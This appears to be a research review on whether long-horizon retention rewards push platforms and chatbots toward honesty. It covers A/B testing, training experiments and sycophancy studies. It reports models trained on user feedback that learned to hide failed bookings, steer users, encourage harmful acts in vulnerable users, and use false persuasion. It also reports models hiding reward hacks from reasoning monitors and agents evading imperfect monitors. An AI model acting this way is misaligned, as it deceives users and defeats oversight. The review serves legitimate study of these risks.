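Across 200 tests of 1,098 new versions against existing ones, conclusions from the index agreed with the two-month results about 95 percent of the time. But a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 80 percent of the time, because about that share of versions had no significant effect after two months.

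For every 100 versions that had a significant benefit after two months, Netflix would have launched 65 if it had relied on the index. It would also have launched about 17 others whose benefit was not significant, but never one that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are worthwhile overall, because Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 percent more tests.

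Netflix has continued in this direction. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to compare a new stand-in measure with its old one. Netflix adopted the new measure and has since computed it for 257 tests.

These results don't rule out the kind of reversal Facebook observed. The two-month average includes the first two weeks, so the two figures are more likely to agree, and two months may be too short for users to change their habits. Netflix also chooses its own catalogue, whereas Facebook and YouTube carry material from anyone who finds that a misleading headline attracts clicks.

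The experts also said that reversals were more common when a company changed its signals of content quality or relevance, as clickbait filters do, when a game pushed players too hard to spend money, and in certain pricing tests. Most platform tests probably have nothing to do with deception, so a low rate of reversals among all tests is weak evidence of a low rate among tests that involve deception.

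### Chronological feeds

Several platforms have kept some users for months or years on chronological feeds, which mostly show the newest posts first, instead of ranked feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend substantially less time on the platform and are less likely to keep using it. In 2018, Facebook found that time spent had dropped by 3 percent after ten days and was still falling. In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter users who had been in a chronological group since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day.

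So a system that optimizes people's immediate reactions doesn't necessarily drive them away. Predicted clicks and comments contain a lot of information about what people want to see, and much of it still applies years later. But the ranked feeds in these experiments also included quality filters. The results show that ranking by both engagement and quality beats a roughly chronological feed, but not that ranking by engagement alone would.

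### Which experiments become public

Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that published research exaggerates how often results reverse, because reversals make better stories. A company also has an incentive to publicize an experiment in which treating users well was profitable.

Other kinds of selection could hide reversals. If a company stops a test after two weeks, nobody learns what would have happened in the second year. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end tests early when the effects are very large in either direction, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. They identified only seven platforms that had tested a single feature for three months or more. As a result, companies have little evidence about whether changes that looked bad at first would have had better results later.

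The stand-ins can also become unreliable once a company starts to optimize them. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a strong link between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity rises, but there is no reason to expect day-60 activity to rise too. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by rewarding a model for whatever predicts retention in past data.

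Asking users directly about trust doesn't solve the problem either. Facebook asked users whether they thought the company cared about them, and most product changes had no statistically significant effect on their answers, even in large samples. One internal document described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. The company's tests could therefore all miss a change that slightly reduced users' trust.

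### A test that succeeds while the product loses users

Short tests can be wrong even if every user reacts immediately. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a simple model in which people join a platform at a steady rate and leave at different rates. In each period, a user leaves with probability

(1 − q) × (1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations they get and e is how inclined they are to stay for other reasons. The platform can't observe e, which is 0.75 for half of new users and 0.25 for the other half.

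Suppose a million people join each period. Half belong to a well-served group with q = 0.75, and half to a poorly served group with q = 0.25. The platform tests a new algorithm that raises quality for the poorly served group to about 0.44 but lowers it for the well-served group to about 0.70. The table shows what happens if everyone gets the new algorithm.

| | Well-served group | Poorly served group | Total |
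|---|---|---|---|
| Users before the change | 5.33 million | 1.78 million | 7.11 million |
| Departures per period before the change | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Departures in the first period after it | 594,000 | 375,000 | 969,000 |
| Users in the long run | 4.49 million | 2.37 million | 6.86 million |

In the first period, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1 to 13.6 percent, so the test is a success. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, but in the long run it is 3.5 percent lower, and about 14.6 percent of users leave each period.

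This happens because the two groups change at different speeds. Poorly served users come and go quickly, so the benefit of keeping more of them appears early and soon levels off. Well-served users normally stay a long time, so if they leave slightly more often, their number takes many periods to fall. A chatbot update might follow the same pattern if it pleased casual users with flattery while making experienced users a little more likely to leave.

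This is a theoretical possibility, and Ma has no company data on how often it occurs. It also requires a particular trade-off. In the cases Ma identifies, the poorly served group's proportional gain is more than nine times the other group's proportional loss. Still, a company can measure retention directly, find an improvement, and be wrong about the long run.

### From clickbait to false claims

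Clickbait is an unusually easy deception to catch, because viewers find out within seconds of clicking whether the video matches its title. A series of disappointing clicks can weaken their habit of visiting the platform, even if they don't blame it. The same applies to irrelevant search results and badly targeted notifications. In the terms of the previous section, these are all experience goods.

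A false claim about politics or health can satisfy people for years. Someone who reads that a supplement prevents cancer may feel well, take this as proof, and come back for more advice. YouTube acknowledges this problem, giving the example of viewers who say they are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Its satisfaction surveys can't show that these videos are false, so it also pays people to assess videos' accuracy and consults experts, such as doctors for medical content. It uses their judgments to train software that demotes misinformation even when viewers like it.

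There is some evidence that engagement is a particularly bad guide to quality for political and health content. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that posts with higher engagement tended to be of lower quality, and some said the relationship was stronger for these subjects. A BuzzFeed analysis found that half of the highest-engagement Facebook posts about the 2016 US election were misinformation. In 2021, Facebook stopped using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

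YouTube disputes part of this account. It says it has seen no evidence that misinformation and similar content is more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos. Both accounts could be right, since most false videos may attract little attention while a few spread widely. A claim that puts off most viewers may also delight the people who believe it, so demoting it could please the majority but lose some of the believers, with an uncertain effect on total engagement.

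People may also be better judges when a platform asks them to reflect. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to say that a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. But the survey doesn't measure whether a post is true, and someone who believes a false post may well consider it worth their time.

None of these findings shows whether false claims cause a platform to lose users. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Sigerson and colleagues report an experiment that varied only the accuracy of what people saw and then measured whether they kept coming back. The quality scores that seem to improve retention cover many things besides accuracy, including spam, nudity and clickbait. After YouTube began demoting misinformation and similar content in 2019, US watch time for such videos from recommendations to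 non-subscribers fell by 70 percent, but that figure doesn't measure whether people came to use YouTube more.

The 2020 chronological-feed experiments come closest to testing whether people use a feed less when its content is less reliable. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people 70 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, and they spent 20 percent less time on the platform. But the feed also changed almost everything else they saw, so the drop could have come from less interesting posts rather than less reliable ones.

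A platform could answer the question by turning off only its demotion of false political and health claims for a random group of users, then following them for two years. The platform would knowingly be exposing them to false claims, some of which could harm their health. If they stayed as long as everyone else, the experiment would show that the platform had no reason to protect them, even over a two-year horizon.

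## Experiments that train and test language models

A holdout experiment can show a company which of two versions of a product keeps more users. Training a language model requires much more detailed information, because it involves selecting which individual replies to make more likely. If a user leaves in March because of a false answer in January, the departure provides very little information about which replies those should be.

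### How little a departure reveals about a reply

Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's users leave each month, and some habit of the model, such as overstating its confidence, raises that figure to 5.1 percent. For a service with 100 million users, the habit costs 100,000 extra departures a month. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users a company must put in each of two groups to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference:

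n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / D²

With a usual departure rate p of 0.05 and a difference D of 0.001, the test needs 16p(1 − p)/D² = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001², or 760,000 users per group. The largest chat services could run that test on a whole model.

The company couldn't run this experiment on a single reply. If each user encounters the habit ten times a month and every occasion matters equally, one occasion raises the chance of leaving by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many users, so each group would need 76 million. Even then, the company would learn only the average effect of such replies, not whether a particular reply drove away a particular person.

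Small changes in style are far easier to detect in ratings. If flattery raises the share of replies that get a thumbs-up from 50 to 55 percent, the same rule requires only 1,600 ratings per group, and users give them immediately. A model can therefore learn that flattery pleases users long before it could learn that flattery drives them away, even if the eventual loss is larger than the gain.

Delay makes this worse because the developer may have updated the model several times before users leave, so their departures reflect the behavior of an older version. People also cancel because they have finished a project or found a cheaper service, and the developer often doesn't know why a particular user left.

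A developer could train a second model to predict from conversations which users will leave, then use its predictions to score every reply immediately. But that model would have to learn tiny effects from the same noisy data, and a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to exploit its mistakes.

The training experiments described here avoid the problem because none of them rewards a model for retention. Their rewards come from users' immediate reactions, simulated consequences, or a direct measure of whether the listener ended up with false beliefs.

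### Training on immediate reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which the reward stopped at the end of each conversation, after only one or two turns. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played users who talked with it and gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

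They chose four settings in which they expected trouble, and harmful behavior appeared in all of them within a few rounds of training.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Say that the booking succeeded, or avoid admitting that it failed |
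| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The booking setting is the clearest case of deception. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to hide it. A real traveler would discover the missing ticket at the airport, if not before, and would probably know the model was to blame. But the reward covered only the conversation, so V in the break-even inequality was zero and the later discovery did not lower the model's reward. A longer horizon should discourage this kind of lie.

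Williams and colleagues also tried to discourage this behavior by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and discard those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

The researchers note that users would probably have discovered the original lies eventually, whereas the steering seems harder to detect. Someone who decides to stay at home never finds out that the booking tool was broken. If the reward had covered months of use, it might have had the same result as the filter, removing the lie that travelers discover but not the steering.

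Several versions of the filter reduced harmful behavior in some settings, but none was clearly best. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data.

### Harm to a small minority

Most people are unlikely to reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a further test in which only 2 percent of the simulated users in the therapy setting did so. The model received background information that described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 percent and to behave appropriately with everyone else, and did so even when the background information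 didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

Such targeting would be hard to detect in retention figures. If it doubled the monthly departure rate among the vulnerable users, from 5 to 10 percent, the rate for all users would rise only from 5 to 5.1 percent. The company would again need about 760,000 people per group to detect the change. If it knew which users were vulnerable, a few hundred per group would be enough. But the targeted users might not leave at all, because the model targeted them based on their approval of what it told them.

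Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, their scores were no different.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as 10 steps, but the training was so unstable that they saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a longer horizon would have made the model more honest or better at manipulation. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve, if nothing else changes.

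The experiment also can't show how common the problem would be in practice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, since a user who takes the harmful action always has a good experience. But the experiment does show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit such users if they exist. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large. OpenAI has also used thumbs-up data to train a deployed model, so this kind of training does happen in practice.

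Deception can also earn reward when the reward depends on changing the listener's mind rather than pleasing them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for shifting another model's beliefs increased its use of several manipulative strategies. Of the 42 strategies compared, misrepresentation and false information were among those most strongly associated with a change of belief. Several legitimate strategies also worked, so the model didn't need to deceive to earn the reward, but nothing in the reward discouraged deception.

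### Showing raters what happened next

Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose removing this incentive by simulating the consequences of the advice and showing them to the rater before asking for a rating. They call the rater's view after seeing these consequences *hindsight*.

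The main experiment was set in an online shop. A simulated customer chose among three products and had a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. After the conversation, the customer bought a product or left without buying anything.

For ordinary training, a larger language model acting as the rater compared two such conversations and picked the better one. For hindsight training, the rater first received the outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement. Each method used 10,000 comparisons.

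Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $800 and the customer paid $1,000, the score was 0.8.

With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual results got worse. The average score eventually fell below zero, so customers would have done better buying nothing. In one example, the model claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and actual results improved together, and in the same example the model truthfully said that none of the televisions was suitable.

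The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 200 people. Participants questioned the chatbot, made a decision and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
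| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two models before they knew the outcome, but afterwards they rated the honest model more than a point higher. The sample-size rule also works for ratings if their variance replaces p × (1 − p). With that change, about 26 people per group would be enough to detect the later difference.

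This is good evidence for the central claim of the long-horizon argument, that honest advice earns more reward when its consequences count. But hindsight training does much more than extend the horizon. The rater learned about every purchase immediately and knew which conversation had led to it, so there was no credit-assignment problem. In the break-even inequality, q was 1 and T was 0 for every false claim that led to a bad purchase. A reward based on months of retention has none of these advantages, because a real buyer might take months to notice a missing feature, blame the manufacturer and never tell the chatbot's developer.

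Deception that prevents a purchase may still go undetected. In the test with people, those who bought nothing got no new information, so customers wouldn't have found out if the chatbot had talked them out of buying a suitable television. The chatbot that steered travelers away from booking escaped detection for the same reason. In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues found that customers' satisfaction matched their actual results more closely when they had fuller information about outcomes.

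The method also depends on how much information the simulator has. In the shop, the product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution. If someone asks whether to settle a lawsuit, the simulator would need information about what the court would have decided.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot an incentive to deceive. The developer can have the simulator predict outcomes without using the conversation, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by making the simulator's predictions more optimistic. This removes one incentive to deceive but doesn't correct the simulator's own mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures insomnia, the rater will see satisfied customers and training will reward the chatbot for recommending it.

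The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping. Models trained on hindsight ratings did better than those trained on immediate ratings on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although both had trained only on the shop. The effect on sycophancy was small. On one measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight ratings 0.667.

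### Penalizing false beliefs

If the developer already knows the truth, the reward can penalize deception itself, without waiting for any consequences. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a measure of how far a conversation moves the listener away from the truth:

(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of statements by the speaker

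Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, pool or new roof, and a buyer starts by thinking each feature is 50 percent likely. The buyer's beliefs are off by 0.5 on each feature, or 2 in total. If the seller makes four statements that leave the buyer 90 percent sure of all four features, the beliefs are off by 0.1 for the garden and 0.9 for each of the others, or 2.8 in total. The measure is (2.8 − 2)/4 = 0.2. A negative value would mean the seller had brought the buyer closer to the truth. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

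In practice, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs. Across 60 conversations rated by 20 people, the scores had a correlation of 0.79 with people's judgments of deceptiveness, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

Abdulhai and colleagues first tested existing models without telling them to deceive. Training models to follow instructions made them more honest on some tasks and less honest on others. Llama-3.1-8B's deception score on nutrition advice fell from 0.44 to 0.13 after this training, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 on a task where it tried to get a buyer to view a house. The sale gave the model a reason to mislead the buyer, and the simulation ended before the buyer could react to the truth.

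The researchers then trained the smaller model on the house task with a penalty for moving the buyer away from the truth. The most successful version scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version of the same model, a reduction of 78 percent. Asking for honesty was less reliable. One large model scored 0.75 despite being instructed to be truthful.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the training did not significantly sacrifice task performance, but the trained model's task score was 0.40, about a quarter below the standard model's 0.53. It's not clear that honesty caused the drop. They used another method to train a model to maximize only the task score, and it also scored 0.40, with a deception score of 0.44. Training on a filtered set of example conversations reduced another model's deception score to 0.25 and kept its task score at 0.52. At least in this task,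 a developer may be able to reduce deception substantially with little loss in task performance.

This penalty applies even if the buyer never discovers the deception, so it doesn't depend on q, e, T or V. However, a seller who keeps quiet about a flooded basement doesn't change the buyer's beliefs, so the measure records no deception. The seller is penalized only if the facts they choose to share lead the buyer to infer something false.

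The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the researchers trained and tested the model with the same measure, so the model may have learned partly to score well with the language model that estimates beliefs. As with simulated consequences, someone has to supply the facts, which is easy for an invented house but often impossible for a real user's question.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

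Most methods can penalize only deception that someone detects. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an AI agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses reward whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's average reward, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle to get around. More training may then make it better at evading the monitor.

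Suppose breaking the rule adds 1 to the model's reward, the monitor catches 20 percent of violations, and the penalty for each one caught is 10. The expected penalty is 2, so obeying earns more reward on average. But if training leads the model to a kind of violation that the monitor catches only 5 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.5, and breaking the rule earns more. With a penalty of 100, breaking the rule earns more only if the monitor catches fewer than 1 percent of such violations.

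A user's departure is also a penalty for detected deception, and a longer horizon increases that penalty. In the earlier example of a lie that users catch at once, the gain was 0.5, the relationship was worth 50, and half of the users who caught the lie left. If the system found a subtler lie that only 1 percent of users catch, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25. That is less than the 0.5 gain, so the reward would favor lying. If a longer horizon raised the value of the relationship to 200, the expected loss would be 1, and the reward would favor honesty again.

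So a longer horizon makes fewer lies worthwhile, but the remaining lies are those users are least likely to catch. It also increases the reward for concealment. In this example, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.25 when the relationship is worth 50 and by 1 when it is worth 200. Whether training produces honesty or better-hidden deception depends on which the model learns first and whether any lie can be hidden well enough to be worthwhile. In the booking experiment, the model learned steering, which the filter for false claims didn't catch.

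Google observed a related effect in a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that put pressure on this text. The run was not part of any production model. The researchers looked for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended.

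Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only those words would have wrongly concluded that reward hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

When the researchers removed the training process's access to the reasoning in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence is about coding-style shortcuts and how they appear to a monitor, not lies to users, but it shows that a visible sign of misconduct can become rarer while the misconduct becomes more common.

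A model's reasoning can be misleading even without such pressure. Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy models write private reasoning before replying, although they had never trained it on such text. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Baum's analysis likewise finds that training can favor self-serving reasoning when the reward depends only on results. An auditor looking for an admitted intention to deceive might instead find sincere-sounding concern for the user.

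The concealment problem is smaller when the developer knows the truth. If the reward depends on how well the listener's beliefs match the facts, a subtle lie gets the same penalty as an obvious one that misleads the listener equally. But developers can check beliefs against the facts only for some questions. Baum warns that a model that can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to obey the rules only during safety training. A chatbot could similarly learn to be accurate on questions that resemble its honesty training and agreeable on the rest.

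When a model's grader and its users want different things, training may also teach the model to do what the grader wants, because only the grader's judgment affects the reward.

In that case, the choice of grader could matter more than the horizon the company has in mind. Even if a company cares about users' trust over many years, training may teach the model to give answers that merely look trustworthy if the grader rewards them. A grader that predicts retention has the same weakness wherever its predictions are wrong.

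### Models that expect to meet again

A model might also be more honest when its instructions say that an interaction will continue. This effect is separate from what a long-horizon reward teaches. A model can take future rounds into account because it has read about them, even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. A model whose training rewarded long relationships might behave accordingly even when its instructions don't mention the future.

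The Confidence Game test is one example of such prompted behavior, since the model bluffed less when its instructions put more weight on a later fee. Other researchers have used the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play it repeatedly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

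Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing to another.

Someone who defects against a cooperative partner therefore gains 7 points now but loses 13 points in each later round if the partner never cooperates again. At an 80 percent chance of continuing, four more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss is 52 points and cooperating earns more. At a 20 percent chance, only a quarter of a round follows on average, so the expected loss is about 3 points and defecting earns more. The gain and the expected loss are equal at 35 percent.

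A player who responds to the future as the theory predicts should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier study by Akata and colleagues in which changing the chance that the game would continue had no measurable effect on GPT-4's cooperation. That chance strongly affects what people do. GPT-4 also tended not to forgive a partner who had defected once.

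GPT-5.2 was a cooperative partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which of six standard strategies best described its choices, and none of its play fitted always defecting. When the players could chat only before the first round, 47 percent of its play fitted *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Another 43 percent fitted the grim trigger, the one-strike rule from the trust game. When they could chat before every round, the share for tit-for-tat rose to 66 percent, the share for the grim trigger fell to zero, and about 23 percent of play fitted always cooperating.

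A player who cared about future rounds might choose these strategies, but the experiment can't show that GPT-5.2 chose them for that reason. The chance of another round was always 80 percent, so there was no shorter game to compare. Anwar and Georgalos suspect that GPT-5.2 relied on tit-for-tat because the strategy is prominent in the game theory texts in its training data. If so, it might cooperate in a familiar game but behave differently in a real business relationship with the same incentives.

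Cooperation is also only an indirect measure of honesty. The game tests one kind of reliability, whether players keep a promise to cooperate. But both players saw each other's choices after every round, so a broken promise was immediately obvious. In terms of the inequality, q was 1 and T was close to 0. A model that keeps its promises under those conditions might still mislead a customer about something the customer can't check.

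The human players ended up cooperating less with the AI than people did with one another. Anwar and Georgalos compared them with 108 people who had played the same game in pairs in an earlier experiment. In the first three of seven games, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 80 percent of the time, at least as often as the human pairs cooperated. By the last three games, the human pairs cooperated 94 percent of the time when they chatted only at the start and 99 percent when they chatted before every round. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 stayed at about 82 percent under both chat conditions.

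People also seemed less willing to forgive the AI. In the last three games with a single chat at the start, the most common strategy among people who played against GPT-5.2 was the grim trigger, at an estimated 49 percent. Among human pairs, the most common was tit-for-tat (55 percent), which resumes cooperation as soon as the other player does. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and many asked it about its strategy or promised to cooperate. A developer whose model faced such users would have a lot to lose from a visible betrayal, but these participants could see every move the model made.

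## Experiments on whether users lose trust and leave

The argument that long-horizon rewards favor honesty requires users to notice when a system flatters or deceives them, trust it less as a result, and then use it less or leave. Each step can fail separately. Someone may notice that a chatbot always agrees with them and like it for that reason, or distrust it and keep using it anyway.

Most experiments use questionnaires to ask people how much they trust a chatbot and how likely they are to use it again, which is much easier than waiting to see whether they come back. Most also study sycophancy rather than outright lies. Sycophancy is deceptive when it leaves someone with a false belief, such as that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel.

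### One conversation with a flattering model

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

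People preferred the flattering model on every measure. On seven-point scales, they rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher, their trust in its ability 0.43 points higher and their trust in its integrity 0.45 points higher. They also rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions, an increase of 13 percent.

The published confidence interval implies that this last difference is about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). At that size, a random person from the flattered group would be more willing to return than a random person from the other group about 58 percent of the time. The effect is modest, but it goes against the long-horizon argument, which depends on flattered users being less willing to return.

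The other two experiments used written scenarios. Participants imagined being someone who, by clear consensus on an online forum, was in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticized them. People rated the flattering reply, which defended them, higher and were more willing to return to its source. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but flattery still increased trust.

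Few participants seem to have noticed the flattery. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title, reports that people who talked with the flattering model called it objective or fair about as often as people who talked with the critical one. After the live conversations, the flattered group also felt 25 percent more in the right and was 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. If a friendship ends because nobody apologized, the user may never connect the loss with the chatbot.

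The main weakness of the live experiment is that it compared the approving model only with one that condemned everyone, including people who may have behaved reasonably. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to blame, but not that they prefer it to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

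Participants also rated the model before the researchers told them that its opinion had been fixed in advance. Asking the same questions again afterward would have tested how people react to discovering that a chatbot's support was insincere.

### Three weeks of flattery

Flattery might please people at first but irritate them with repetition. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,364 people over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group without a chatbot.

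Participants assigned a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics on which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version of the chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because the model tended to approve of what users said even when it wasn't told to, the researchers added a second step that removed approving language from the neutral version's answers. This gave them a balanced comparison, which the earlier experiments lacked.

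From the start, people felt better understood by the flattering version of the chatbot than by the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. They also consistently found the flattering version more helpful, felt better after using it and were more inclined to follow its advice.

Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends or family. They still preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller with the flattering version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

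At the end, participants' ratings of how much each version of the chatbot had validated or challenged them matched what the researchers intended. So the flattered group recognized that the chatbot was supportive, but did not think less of it for this.

Flattery made users less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. The flattered group rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues link part of this difference to how closely the chatbot matched friends and family in making people feel understood. Someone who finds their friends slightly less satisfying has no obvious reason to blame the chatbot, and might turn to it more often.

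The study can't show whether flattery would make people leave, because the researchers paid participants to come back. Participants earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations. About 84 percent of those with a chatbot finished, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. But with about 350 people in each group, the rule of thumb used earlier for departure rates implies that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more, and a commercial service would care about much smaller losses.

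Three weeks may also be too short. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra advertisements, and some bad advice would take longer than three weeks to cause trouble.

Repeated friendly contact doesn't necessarily increase trust, though. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people chatted with a friend-like AI for five consecutive days and kept a journal in a comparison condition. They rated AI as considerably more empathetic after the chats than after journaling (67.8 versus 51.6 on average), but their trust in AI chatbots was almost the same (3.30 versus 3.25).

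### Which chatbot people choose

A person who rates one chatbot highly might still switch after trying another. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore had another 500 people try all three styles, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of them, 54.6 percent chose the flattering style, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. So some users value being challenged, but they were a minority. Each participant had only three turns with each version before choosing.

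Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar split between what people enjoyed and what they thought they gained. Lee (2026) describes their experiment in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings.

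People who talked with the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. If these preferences carry over to real use, training a model to challenge people more might teach them more but lead them to use it less.

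Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports an experiment on a broader set of decisions, with 1,500 people and 30 situations from economics and the social sciences, including moral, strategic and factual choices. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. They also did not seek AI advice more often on the tasks where it pushed people further toward extremes.

The advice was measurably sycophantic, favoring considerations that supported users' initial leanings. On average, it still moved people away from those leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. People who used AI more often outside the experiment moved further from their initial leanings, so there was no sign that regular use had made them more vulnerable to flattery.

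These studies may disagree largely because they used different kinds of questions. Someone choosing between investments probably wants useful information, while someone describing a quarrel may mostly want sympathy. If so, flattery attracts people most on personal questions, where they are also least likely to discover that the answer was wrong.

### Obvious flattery and quiet agreement

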